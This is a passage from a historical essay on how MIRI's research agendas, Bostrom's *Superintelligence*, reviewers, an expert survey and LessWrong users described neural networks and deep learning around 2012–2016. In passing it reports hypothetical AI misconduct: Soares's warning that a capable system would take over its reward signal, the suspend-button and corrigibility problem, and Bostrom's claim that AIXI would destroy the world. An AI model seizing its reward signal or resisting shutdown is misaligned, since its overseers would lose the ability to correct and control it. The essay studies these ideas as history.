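Soares also retold a well-known parable about a program that learns to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from those of empty woods. It does well on the pictures held back for testing but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and it had learned to detect brightness. People usually tell this story about a neural network, but Soares wrote only of "an algorithm". He used the story to warn that a program trained on scenes of happy people might treat cheap mechanical dolls that imitate happiness as equally good.

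In a footnote to the same paper, Soares addressed why programmers should not simply control an AI with a reward signal, which is how DeepMind trained DQN. He answered that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could take over the signal. He did not mention the DQN preprint, which had appeared over a year earlier, or the *Nature* paper, which appeared a few weeks later.

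The papers cited several people closely associated with neural networks, but for other work. Soares cited Andrew Ng, who had helped build Google's cat detector, for a 2000 paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. He cited Jürgen Schmidhuber, a longtime neural network researcher, for a theory that explains curiosity as a drive to compress data. The agenda cited DeepMind's Shane Legg for the measure of intelligence that he and Hutter derived from AIXI.

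The omission matters most where both papers discuss "multi-level world models". Soares thought an AI would need to describe its surroundings at several levels, since people rarely think about everyday things atom by atom. He wrote that any research on building such models from sense data could help. Deep networks were then the best-known programs that built layered descriptions from raw data. They were obvious candidates for this research, though not quite what Soares wanted, because a network's layers describe an image rather than the causes behind it.

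### Starting with unlimited computing power

Soares explained the method behind these papers in a July 2015 post, "MIRI's Approach". MIRI tried to find out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it efficiently. If nobody can describe a solution even with unlimited computing power, solving the problem requires something other than faster computers.

The agenda illustrates the idea with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a move in chess does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programs like Deep Blue approximate that search, and their programmers can explain why the shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a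 similar description of an ideal for general intelligence.

MIRI's researchers granted that in many fields the application comes before the theory, but they claimed that theory has to come first where mistakes kill people and tests can't cover everything. The agenda's web page, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gives another reason to start with theory. Little was known about how advanced AI systems would work, so MIRI concentrated on concepts that seemed likely to be useful for any design.

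DQN provides some support for this approach, because Q-learning had defined the ideal quantity long before anyone trained a network to estimate it from pixels. But an engineer can't tell from the definition alone whether the network's estimates are right in a new situation. AlexNet provides less support, because it worked even though nobody had a formal definition of what makes a picture a picture of a cat, not even one that would take unlimited computing power to apply.

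### A theory for any design

The four papers illustrate how a theory meant to fit every design can be a poor fit for the ones people actually build. The Löbian obstacle applies to provers, and the indifference formula needs a utility function that someone can write down and edit. The concerns about reward signals and misleading training data apply directly to neural networks, but they are also the parts of the papers that rely least on the new mathematics.

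Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this criticism in a section titled "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" They called irrelevance a "hazard of any attempt to do work in advance" and argued that it was wiser to begin early than to develop all the theory at the last minute. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't settle which topics to study. They had chosen topics that few others were studying, and by that standard neural networks as a whole were a poor choice. But very few people were working on making neural networks safe or understandable, as Olah and his colleagues told Open Philanthropy a few months later.

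Their other reply was that the designs people build may be the problem. They accepted that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might become superintelligent, but doubted that anyone could align such systems with human interests. This is the opacity argument again. If that argument is right, a theory that suits only well-understood designs is still worth having, provided that the people building powerful AI are willing to change their designs to suit it, though the agenda does not explain why they would be.

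Soares and Fallenstein later revised the agenda and gave it the same title as the web page. The revision still does not mention neural networks, but it is more cautious. They replaced the claim that theory must come first in safety-critical work with a call for only "certain theoretical insights", and wrote that the agenda would make alignment "markedly" rather than "drastically" easier. They also acknowledged that the problems may never be fully solved.

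### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It considers how people could make highly capable AI act as intended if that AI resembles the machine learning systems of the time. Taylor et al. (2016) explore eight research areas and note that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. This was a change of policy, since MIRI had deliberately limited its 2014 agenda to problems that few other people were working on.

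Taylor et al. organised the areas around two approaches, and took the names for both from Soares and Fallenstein. Value specification means giving a system the right objective. Error tolerance means designing it to avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Highly reliable agent designs, the heading that had taken up most of the 2014 agenda, is not one of the two. MIRI did not present this omission as a retreat. It called the machine learning work a new project when introducing a talk on the subject from that year's EA Global conference, and Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, still used the problem of a suspend button to explain the field to an audience at Google.

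The talk lists six problems with highly capable systems, and several come almost unchanged from the earlier papers. One, the difficulty of specifying goals about the real world, is the diamond problem. Another is that training data can leave test examples ambiguous. Soares devoted a section of his value learning paper to this problem and proposed that a system should notice such gaps and ask its operators about them. The list also includes the problem that people may find a capable system's actions hard to evaluate, which matters a great deal for a network that learns from human judgements of what it does.

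## How Superintelligence describes neural networks

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had many readers outside mathematics and computer science, unlike MIRI's technical papers, and some of them will have learned from it what a neural network is. Bostrom introduced the subject in about two pages of his first chapter, a 25-page survey of how AI had developed and what it could do.

### A revival in the 1990s

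Bostrom described the history of AI as repeated periods of hope that ended in disappointment. Many early programs relied on something close to exhaustive search, which becomes impractical as problems grow. In his example, a program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of lines, with five options for each line. A five-line proof takes at most 3,125 attempts, but a fifty-line proof could take about 8.9 × 10³⁴. The expert systems of the 1980s also disappointed people, because the small ones were of little use and the large ones cost too much to build and update.

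*Superintelligence* describes neural networks as helping AI recover in the 1990s, along with genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate solutions and keep the best. Both methods seemed to avoid the brittleness of good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), in which one slightly wrong assumption by the programmers could produce complete nonsense.

Bostrom credited neural networks with "graceful degradation", which means that minor damage usually makes a network slightly worse instead of stopping it. If a unit adds up 100 inputs of 0.1 each, losing one lowers the total from 10 to 9.9. A rule-based program that reaches a diagnosis through a chain of five rules may fail to reach it if one rule is lost.

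Bostrom considered it important that neural networks learn from examples. A network trained on sonar signals could distinguish submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts, without anyone first having to decide how to define the categories or weigh the features. He explained that backpropagation had made it possible to train networks with hidden layers, and that faster computers then made these networks practical. He called neural networks "an important approach in machine learning" and noted that more than 150,000 academic papers had been written about them.

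Bostrom's description is accurate and much more favourable to neural networks than Yudkowsky's essays. But apart from the number of papers, most of it could have appeared in a textbook from the 1990s. Bostrom doesn't use the term "deep learning" in the main text of the chapter, or mention ImageNet or DeepMind. LessWrong's *Superintelligence Reading Group* accordingly summarised neural networks as one of the techniques that succeeded GOFAI in the 1990s.

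Bostrom described neural networks and genetic algorithms, then added that he did not mean "to sing the praises of these two methods" or to rank them above the many other methods in machine learning.

### Maximum likelihood and the ideal Bayesian agent

Bostrom's reason was that seemingly unrelated methods often do versions of the same mathematical calculation, which researchers had come to see more clearly over the previous twenty years. He wrote that many neural networks are classifiers that perform maximum likelihood estimation. They look for the settings that make the observed data most probable.

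Suppose a ship's crew has recorded ten sonar echoes of a certain kind, and seven of them came from mines. A network has to output p, the probability that an echo of this kind comes from a mine. For any value of p, the probability of this particular record is p⁷ × (1 − p)³. Three values give the following results:

| p | Likelihood of the record | A Bayesian agent's belief in p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
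| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | 13% |

Of the values between 0 and 1, 0.7 gives the highest likelihood, so maximum likelihood selects it. A network approaches the maximum likelihood in small steps. Its error on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, lowering the total error is the same as raising the likelihood. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet with this kind of error.

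An ideal Bayesian agent gives a probability to every possible world instead of selecting a single value. Its starting probabilities, called its prior, are higher for simpler worlds. When it observes something, it rules out every world that conflicts with the observation and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 100%. Bostrom compared the probabilities to sand on a sheet of paper, with an area marked out for each possible world. After an observation, the agent takes the sand from the areas it has ruled out and spreads it over the areas that are left.

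To keep the sonar example small, suppose p can only be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the agent starts by giving each value a probability of one third. Each value stands for a large group of possible worlds, and every echo rules out some worlds in each group. The last column of the table shows the agent's beliefs after the ten echoes, calculated by dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three. To predict the next echo, the agent averages the three values, weighted by those beliefs, and gets about 0.67.

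That is close to the 0.7 from maximum likelihood. The gap is wider with less data. After a single echo, from a mine, maximum likelihood would select 0.9, the highest value available, while the agent's average would be only about 0.74. Maximum likelihood is a shortcut that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis, which usually makes little difference when there are many examples.

Bostrom's agent also has a utility function, like the agent in MIRI's corrigibility paper, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If hitting a mine loses 100 points and a detour loses 5, sailing on has an expected loss of 67 points, so the agent takes the detour.

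Nobody can build this ideal agent because it would need too much computation, which is much the same reason that nobody can run AIXI, a closely similar agent. Bostrom gave the example of worlds that consist only of a single screen with 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each on or off. Even this limited set contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ worlds, more than all the computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. He therefore described AI as a search for shortcuts that give up some of the ideal's accuracy or generality but still perform well on the problems people care about.

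*Superintelligence* describes neural networks as one shortcut among several, along with decision trees, support vector machines and logistic regression. These methods differ in how much time and memory they need, what they assume about the data, how easily people can add outside knowledge and how transparent they are. Choosing between them means trading some of these properties for others.

### One shortcut among many?

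Bostrom's common framework is correct, but it doesn't help much in judging which shortcut will achieve the most. If you removed every layer of AlexNet except the last and connected that layer directly to the pixels, the result would be a form of logistic regression. The framework covers both programs, and both would maximise likelihood. But the reduced one could only add up evidence pixel by pixel, while AlexNet's hidden layers, which were what mattered in 2012, let it learn features of an image and then features made of those features.

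The ImageNet contest had tested two of the methods on Bostrom's list on the same task, and AlexNet, a neural network, had done far better than the support vector machines that won before it. This result is consistent with Bostrom's statement that every algorithm has its own strengths and weaknesses, but he didn't consider whether one of them had recently begun to outperform the others.

Bostrom had a reason to be even-handed. Later in the chapter he wrote that AI researchers have typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and overestimated their own pet techniques. Supporters of neural networks had already been disappointed twice, after the perceptron and after the first excitement about backpropagation. He was prudent not to favor them, although by 2014 the evidence for them was much better than it had been on either earlier occasion.

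Bostrom illustrated the framework with Bayesian networks. He added that better ways of approximating Bayesian calculations by random sampling had immediate uses in robotics, genetics and computer vision. But in computer vision, neural networks were already displacing the other methods. Bostrom wrote in a parenthesis that machine learning had "benefited enormously" from faster computers and larger data sets, which was the closest he came to explaining why. AlexNet's creators later gave almost the same explanation for why deep learning had taken so long to succeed.

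Bostrom also did not say in *Superintelligence* how transparent neural networks are compared with other methods. He wrote in chapter 1 only that algorithms differ in transparency. In his 2011 chapter with Yudkowsky, he had written that it might be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated network turned down a mortgage application.

DQN takes the action with the highest estimated score, which is a learned approximation of the ideal agent's decision rule, so it would have suited Bostrom's framework better than any program he described. But the preprint appeared in December 2013, probably too late for him to use. The hardback's Library of Congress number begins with 2013, so the publisher was already preparing the book by then.

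### The state of the art in 2014

Bostrom surveyed the abilities of existing AI in about six pages. The newest results in his table of game-playing programs date from 2012, so he was still updating the survey that year, when AlexNet won.

On vision, Bostrom quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do most things that require thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Bostrom agreed that recognising objects had proved challenging, but wrote that there had been "a fair amount of progress", helped by steadily improving hardware. This understated the progress in naming the object in a photograph, which people do without thinking. The winning error rate on ImageNet, which tests this task, fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013.

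Bostrom suggested that general reasoning might turn out to need only a fairly simple algorithm, as chess had, and that nobody had found it yet. He compared this to astronomy, where Copernicus replaced a system that had grown more complicated for centuries. Bostrom had the right idea but did not use the best recent example of it, which came from deep learning. In image recognition, AlexNet's learned features had just beaten the ones that people had spent years designing.

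Bostrom described modern speech recognition as "based on statistical techniques such as hidden Markov models". A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of sounds that the program cannot observe directly. The program finds the most probable sequence using how likely each sound is to follow another and how likely each is to produce a given slice of the recording. By 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had reported large improvements from using a deep network to match the slices with the sounds. The hidden Markov model still put the sounds in order, so Bostrom's description was not wrong, but it left out deep networks, the part that was improving fastest.

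Bostrom's account of machine translation was up to date. He explained that newer systems learn statistical patterns from texts available in two languages, so their programmers do not need to speak either one. (Yudkowsky had made the same point about Google's Arabic translator in 2008.) Neural networks only began to rival these systems in the autumn of 2014, after the book came out.

The oddest omission is that Bostrom describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerry Tesauro, without mentioning that the part that learned was a neural network. The program reached championship level in 1992. According to Bostrom's table of games, it improved through temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and by playing repeatedly against itself. The network took in a board position and estimated the chance of winning. If it gave one position a 60% chance and the position after the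 next move 70%, training raised the earlier estimate slightly towards the later one.

DQN learned from the difference between successive estimates, much as TD-Gammon had, and its developers described TD-Gammon in their preprint as perhaps the best-known success of reinforcement learning. The table therefore included DQN's most important predecessor, but readers could not tell that it used a neural network. Bostrom probably left this out for lack of space, though he did name genetic algorithms as the method behind a program for the card game FreeCell.

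### Go in about a decade

The last entry in the table is Go. As of 2012, the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year, and Bostrom wrote that at this rate they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

That would have been in 2022, counting from Zen's result, or 2024, counting from the book. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, twenty months after the book was published. The top-ranked player at the time was Ke Jie, whom AlphaGo beat in May 2017.

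The forecast assumed that Go programs would keep improving by one dan a year. Zen used Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a move by playing out many games from it at high speed. If 600 of 1,000 games end in a win, the move scores 60%. Zen also used some machine learning, and programs of its kind were improving steadily. In December 2014, two teams separately reported deep convolutional networks that could choose good moves without any search. AlphaGo then combined such networks with tree search, and progress became much faster than one dan a year.

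Bostrom could not have cited later results, but AlexNet's success at classifying images might have made him less confident in the trend. A Go board is a grid of 19 × 19 points, and strong players judge much of a position by how it looks. That connection is much easier to make in hindsight.

Extrapolating had worked in chess, as Muehlhauser had pointed out a year earlier. But Deep Blue won by doing a familiar kind of search much faster, while AlphaGo relied on a method that had contributed little to the earlier trend in Go. A forecaster who groups methods as approximations of one ideal can easily overlook such a change of method. To predict it, Bostrom would have had to expect more from neural networks than from their rivals because of their recent success.

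Oxford University Press was still preparing the paperback on 2 February 2016, less than a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the European champion, but the paperback kept the forecast in chapter 1 unchanged.

### What reviewers noticed

Reviewers paid little attention to this part of the book. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review submitted to the journal *Futures* in September 2014 and revised the following July, did not mention neural networks. It quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, but only on whether growing complexity might stop machines from becoming much more intelligent than people. The review called the book "markedly more up-to-date" than earlier writing on long-term AI risk, a reasonable comparison because that writing was mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalism.

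In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, published in Scientific American in September 2015, the neuroscientist Christof Koch described software that labels photographs and teaches itself Atari games, and mentioned that training adjusts its weights. When he turned to *Superintelligence*, he didn't point out that Bostrom's survey had nothing comparable, though he did complain that Bostrom never explains how anyone would build a general AI.

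The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in a long essay also called *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat intelligent systems as reward maximisers, and so mistake the problems of one approach for problems with AI in general. The ideal agent in chapter 1, with its fixed utility function, is a clear example. Goertzel preferred to think of an AI as a complex system that absorbs human values by interacting with people. His criticism has some force against chapter 1, which presents all of AI as an approximation of a single ideal. But the worry about reward remains, because DeepMind had just produced its most famous result by training a network to increase a score.

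A machine learning researcher who later reviewed the book came nearest to identifying what was missing. He argued that deep networks had succeeded because there was finally enough data, not because somebody had a clever new idea, and that the same methods had fallen short in the 1990s for lack of data. He considered data the most obvious route to future AI and complained that Bostrom did not address it at all. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom mentions large data sets in a parenthesis, but the main cause of the breakthroughs needed more discussion. The reviewer also thought Bostrom made too little use of uncertainty when he imagined future AIs, and argued that an intelligent system should often hold back when it doesn't know enough. Bostrom's ideal agent can do this, because waiting is one of the actions whose expected utility it compares.

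In a short review of the paperback, Wilson (2017) cited AlphaGo and Google's new translation system as signs that the prospects for AI had improved, but he did not compare AlphaGo's win with Bostrom's forecast. He also described Google's change as a move to machine learning. Google had in fact switched to a neural network from an older system that, as Bostrom had explained, also learned from data.

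Deep learning does not seem to have made Bostrom expect AI any sooner when he wrote the chapter. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and he thought the experts gave too little probability to later dates. But by August 2026, his home page described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

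## Where Bostrom placed neural networks among the routes to superintelligence

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and left open how it would work inside. He described five possible routes to one: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He did not list artificial neural networks as a separate route.

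### The five routes

Bostrom wrote that he had no blueprint for a general AI, and would not have published one if he had. But he thought such an AI would need, at its core, the ability to learn, cope with uncertainty, extract useful concepts from what it senses, and combine those concepts when it reasons. Early GOFAI systems had mostly neglected these abilities.

In whole brain emulation, technicians would preserve a real brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the neurons and their connections, and a powerful computer would run the result. This requires no new theory of intelligence, but the scans have to capture a lot of detail. Biologists have known since the 1980s how the 302 neurons of a small roundworm connect. Nobody had emulated the worm by 2014, because the wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether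 it excites or inhibits. The diagram is like one of AlexNet's layers without its 60 million weights. Bostrom cited an estimate that the technology might be ready around mid-century, and he was confident that it would not be ready within fifteen years.

The biological route improves human brains, and Bostrom expected more from genetic selection than from drugs. He calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred at most 18.8. The children would then need at least twenty years to grow up. He thought brain-computer interfaces, such as implants, were unlikely to produce superintelligence. Better organisations and networks of people could make humanity more capable, but he thought they would mainly speed up work on the other routes.

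Bostrom places neural networks under the artificial intelligence route. He mentions them in one sentence of the section on that route, as an example of a brain-inspired technique he introduced in chapter 1.

Some summaries of the chapter left out neural networks altogether. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a LessWrong post of September 2014, introduced the AI route as developing intelligent algorithms "by hand". Dan Gordon's *Machine Smart*, a 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, divided the approaches roughly into brain emulation and "pure" AI, with hybrids in between. It described pure AI as owing nothing to the brain and as having only explicit design elements. Neither Grace's description nor Gordon's fits a trained network well, because people write its training procedure by hand but nobody designs its weights. Gordon also wrote that Bostrom expected emulation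 to arrive before AI, which is the reverse of what the book says.

*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a machine learning researcher's blog post, also raises concerns about Bostrom's routes. It warns against letting ideas that are "at worst a misrepresentation of current research" take hold in the public debate, but concedes that Bostrom was looking thirty years or more ahead, which is hard to predict. This partly defends chapter 2, since the method favoured in 2014 might be forgotten by 2044. But Bostrom named current methods when they suited his argument, and he gave genetic algorithms several pages, including a long box on the computing power needed to repeat evolution.

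### Child machine, seed AI or brain template

Within the AI route, Bostrom described several ideas about how people might build a general AI. A trained network matches one of them closely.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. Bostrom took this "child machine" to have a fairly fixed architecture that develops by accumulating content. DQN fits that description, because DeepMind used the same architecture for every game and let the weights change with experience. Turing also suggested teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments.

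Bostrom also quoted Turing on finding a good child machine by trying one, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. Researchers improved deep networks in much the same way.

Unlike a child machine, a "seed AI" can improve its own architecture. Bostrom thought it might begin by trial and error or with help from its programmers, and later understand itself well enough to design better algorithms. Neither AlexNet nor DQN could change its own architecture.

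The remaining idea is to use the brain as a template. Bostrom described a range of ways to do this, from emulating the brain to taking loose inspiration from it. He placed neural networks among the loosely inspired approaches, with hierarchical perception and reinforcement learning. He expected brain science to eventually discover the rest of the brain's basic mechanisms, since there may be only a few. A hybrid that combines parts copied from the brain with invented ones might reach general AI before then, and it need not closely resemble a brain.

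Bostrom thought it was too early to say how much of the brain the first general AI would copy. Machine intelligence might resemble flight, which birds had shown was possible even though the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings, or it might resemble fire, which people first mastered by copying natural fires.

Bostrom recognised that these ideas overlap, pointing out that a child machine's design could be either inspired by the brain or entirely synthetic. A neural network is therefore a child machine whose design borrows loosely from the brain, and Bostrom says nothing in chapter 2 to rule out such a machine becoming generally intelligent.

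Nothing in the chapter indicates that this combination had recently pulled ahead of other approaches. Bostrom's list of core abilities included extracting concepts from sensory data, and Google's cat detector had done a modest version of that in 2012. He also thought that AI depends on theoretical insight, while emulation depends more on technology. He considered it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon have the right insight and write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer. AlexNet had instead succeeded by applying much more data and computing power to methods that were mostly decades old.

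### Why Bostrom preferred mathematics

Bostrom used the term "neuromorphic AI" for AI that borrows principles from the brain without copying it faithfully. He explained most clearly why he disliked it in an article for The Conversation in September 2014, two months after the book came out.

Bostrom wrote that people already knew that the brain "is a neural network", learns by reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. He added that there might be a few more principles to discover, after which somebody could "clobber together" a neuromorphic AI.

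Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach that works from first principles and takes little or nothing from biology. He compared borrowing from biology to copying a classmate's exam answers, which a student can do without understanding the material. A student who works out the answers has to understand it, and he thought people who derive an AI from first principles were likewise more likely to understand it deeply. Like MIRI's researchers, he hoped the developers of the first human-level AI would be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

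He objected for the same reason to brute force, such as running genetic algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, which could substitute for insight. He was most attracted to an indirect approach, in which people first improve their own intelligence through genetic engineering and better institutions, and then build AI more competently. He accepted that this might bring superintelligence sooner.

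The exam comparison is persuasive about people who copy something they don't understand, but some people who borrow from biology do understand what they copy. The running robot that Yudkowsky admired had around twenty neurons copied from an animal, and its builders could explain each one.

A more serious difficulty with the mathematical side is that Bostrom judged a method by where its design came from. Understanding a learning system requires knowing both how the training procedure works and what the system has learned. Backpropagation is exact calculus, and its users can derive every step, but the weights it produces are nearly impossible to interpret. Bostrom thought that any general AI would need learning at its core, so even a system with a sound mathematical derivation could end up full of content that nobody understands.

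Bostrom's own example of AIXI supports his case a little. AIXI has one of the most precise mathematical definitions of any agent, which did not make it safe but let people see the danger without building it. Bostrom wrote that, as best anyone could tell, AIXI would destroy the world if someone had enough computing power to run it.

### How emulation research could backfire

Bostrom returned to neuromorphic AI in chapter 14, on strategy, where he asked whether people who fear AI should support brain emulation instead. An emulation might seem safer because its abilities would be familiar, it would inherit human motives, and it might lead to a slower takeoff.

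He questioned these advantages. People know what human minds can do, but they don't know how a digital mind would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. A rough copy might not preserve the original person's motives, and even a perfect copy might be selfish or cruel.

Bostrom's main objection was that research on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. Scientists would collect vast amounts of data on brain anatomy and build better models of cortical networks. Other researchers could use these to answer questions that matter for AI, such as how the brain stores structured information in memory, and then build a neuromorphic AI. He called this kind of link, where work on one technology tends to lead to another, a "technology coupling".

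Because of the coupling, backing the safest technology can lower the chance of a good outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this chance is 70% if emulation comes first, 50% if synthetic AI does and 30% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that backing emulation research leads to emulation with probability *p* and otherwise to neuromorphic AI. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is better than the 50% for synthetic AI only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is one quarter, backing emulation lowers the chance from 50% to 40%.

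Bostrom gave no such figures, but he seems to have thought *p* was low. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes his conclusion that AI would fairly likely arrive before emulation even if emulation progressed quickly, because of neuromorphic AI "based on partial emulations". He also warned that even after a successful emulation, someone would probably build AI, and people would have to survive that transition too.

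Paul Christiano gave some support to the coupling in a comment on Grace's 2014 post. He saw a continuum between learning principles from brains and copying them in detail. As neuroscience improved, people could use what they learned for other kinds of AI well before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a person. He therefore thought emulation somewhat unlikely, but he expected an unusually big jump in capabilities if it happened.

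Research on brain emulation could plausibly lead to brain-inspired AI, but deep learning took off without much help from brain scans. People could avoid funding emulation and still get an AI they poorly understand.

Bostrom came closer to this when he discussed hardware in the same chapter. He wrote that faster computers might encourage brute-force methods that require little understanding, and that the resulting systems might be harder to control. His examples were genetic algorithms and other methods that generate candidates, evaluate them and discard the failures. Gradient descent is far more efficient than these methods, but it also lets people replace understanding with computing power.

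### Was deep learning neuromorphic?

Chapter 14 describes neuromorphic AI as AI that mimics some aspects of the cortex's organisation but is not faithful enough to be an emulation. By that description, there is a good case for calling the deep learning of 2014 neuromorphic. Convolutional networks descend from a design of about 1980 that imitated the visual cortex, in which early cells respond to small patches of the view and later ones to larger patterns. DQN also had all three features of the brain that Bostrom listed in The Conversation. It was a neural network, it learned by reinforcement and it processed the screen in a hierarchy of layers. In its 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind called DQN's technique of replaying stored experience "biologically inspired".

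The case against treating neural networks as imitations of the brain starts with how researchers chose their methods. AlexNet's designers used a very simple function in each unit because it made training several times faster, whether or not neurons compute anything similar. Biologists had no good evidence that brains use backpropagation. Researchers judged a new network by its error on test pictures, and a more brain-like network that scored worse would have interested few of them. Bostrom's own account of maximum likelihood in chapter 1 doesn't refer to biology either.

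Bostrom's usage also suggests that he did not think neuromorphic AI existed yet. Chapter 14 lists perceptrons and neural networks among the AI techniques people had already taken from biology, as evidence that more borrowing would follow. In The Conversation, he wrote as if neuromorphic AI might still need undiscovered principles. On this reading, the neural networks of 2014 were ingredients of neuromorphic AI rather than examples of it.

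Deep learning fits the definition fairly well, though Bostrom probably had something more advanced in mind. His reason for concern matters more than the label. He worried that such an AI could succeed before its makers understood it, and this applied to deep learning however much it owed to the brain. If Bostrom had based his categories on how well people understand the finished system, neural networks would clearly have been among the routes he wanted to avoid.

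### What experts expected to work

While Bostrom was writing the book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups about the future of AI. They invited 549 people by email, and 170 (31%) responded. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results.

| Group | When asked | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
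| AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 10% |
| TOP100: the 100 most cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |

Every group answered the questionnaire after AlexNet's win. It defined human-level AI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

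| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42% |
| Algorithms learned from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computers | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Systems with a body | 35% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29% |
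| Other methods that somebody already knows | 24% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 21% |
| No method at all | 18% |
| Swarm intelligence | 14% |
| Robotics | 4% |
| Bayesian networks | 3% |

Neural networks came fourth in the survey, with nearly twice the share of logic-based systems. This is a strong result given how few researchers had worked on them in 2010. Respondents could tick ten other approaches as well, so the result is not a forecast that neural networks would lead to AGI. No earlier survey had asked the same question, so it is impossible to tell whether AlexNet made a difference.

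The list also makes support for deep learning hard to measure. It separates neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware, which AlexNet combined, and the published shares do not show how many people chose all three. It also separates neural networks from algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, as if networks no longer counted as borrowing from the brain. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent complained that the list named neural networks when it should have offered machine learning in general. Another believed that only "automatic learning" was promising, but expected it to require many decades and methods not yet known.

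Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups except on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group chose, compared with none of the TOP100 group. About 33 of the roughly 49 votes for emulation therefore came from the AGI group. Without that group, the share falls from 29% to about 16%. Bostrom treated emulation as a separate route and devoted a large part of his argument about strategy to it, but none of the most cited researchers who replied expected it to contribute much.

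The absence of other significant differences is limited evidence that the groups agreed, because the TOP100 group had 29 people. If 40% of them chose neural networks, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, so the survey could have missed even a large gap between the groups. The sample also leaned towards people Müller and Bostrom already knew, since about two thirds of the responses came from attendees of conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted.

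In chapter 1 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported the survey answers about when human-level AI would arrive, how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the results would be, but he left out the question about approaches. He and Müller had included that question partly to make respondents think about what human-level AI involves before giving a date, and they wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

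## What LessWrong users said about deep learning

MIRI's papers and *Superintelligence* took months to write, but LessWrong users could respond to news within hours. The site then had a Main section for finished articles and a Discussion section for everything else, including open threads for short questions. Editors promoted some Main articles to the front page. Many of the remarks about deep learning are in comments, each of which shows only what one user thought at the time.

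### From AlexNet to Google's purchase of DeepMind

In October 2012, weeks after AlexNet's win, a user reposted Yudkowsky's essay on connectionism, and nobody commented. That month, Muehlhauser (who posted as lukeprog) also said that Google did not have "an AGI team", as another user later recalled. Google probably had no such team, but anyone who looked only for teams with AGI as their stated goal would have missed AlexNet.

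After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the opening post of the LessWrong thread *Google may be trying to take over the world* listed the robotics and machine learning companies Google had already bought, and asked whether anyone had had a polite word with Google about not killing all humans by accident. Users replied that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg knew about AI risk, and that Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, had links with the company. One user welcomed the purchase, reasoning that AGI researchers working on smart cars would not be building a dangerous AGI.

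One comment, posted a few weeks after the DQN preprint appeared, is close to a reaction to it, though the writer mentioned neither DQN nor neural networks. The writer noted that DeepMind had been working on game AI as a step towards AGI, and thought this "probably more relevant progress toward AGI than, say, OpenCog", an open-source project that aimed at AGI directly.

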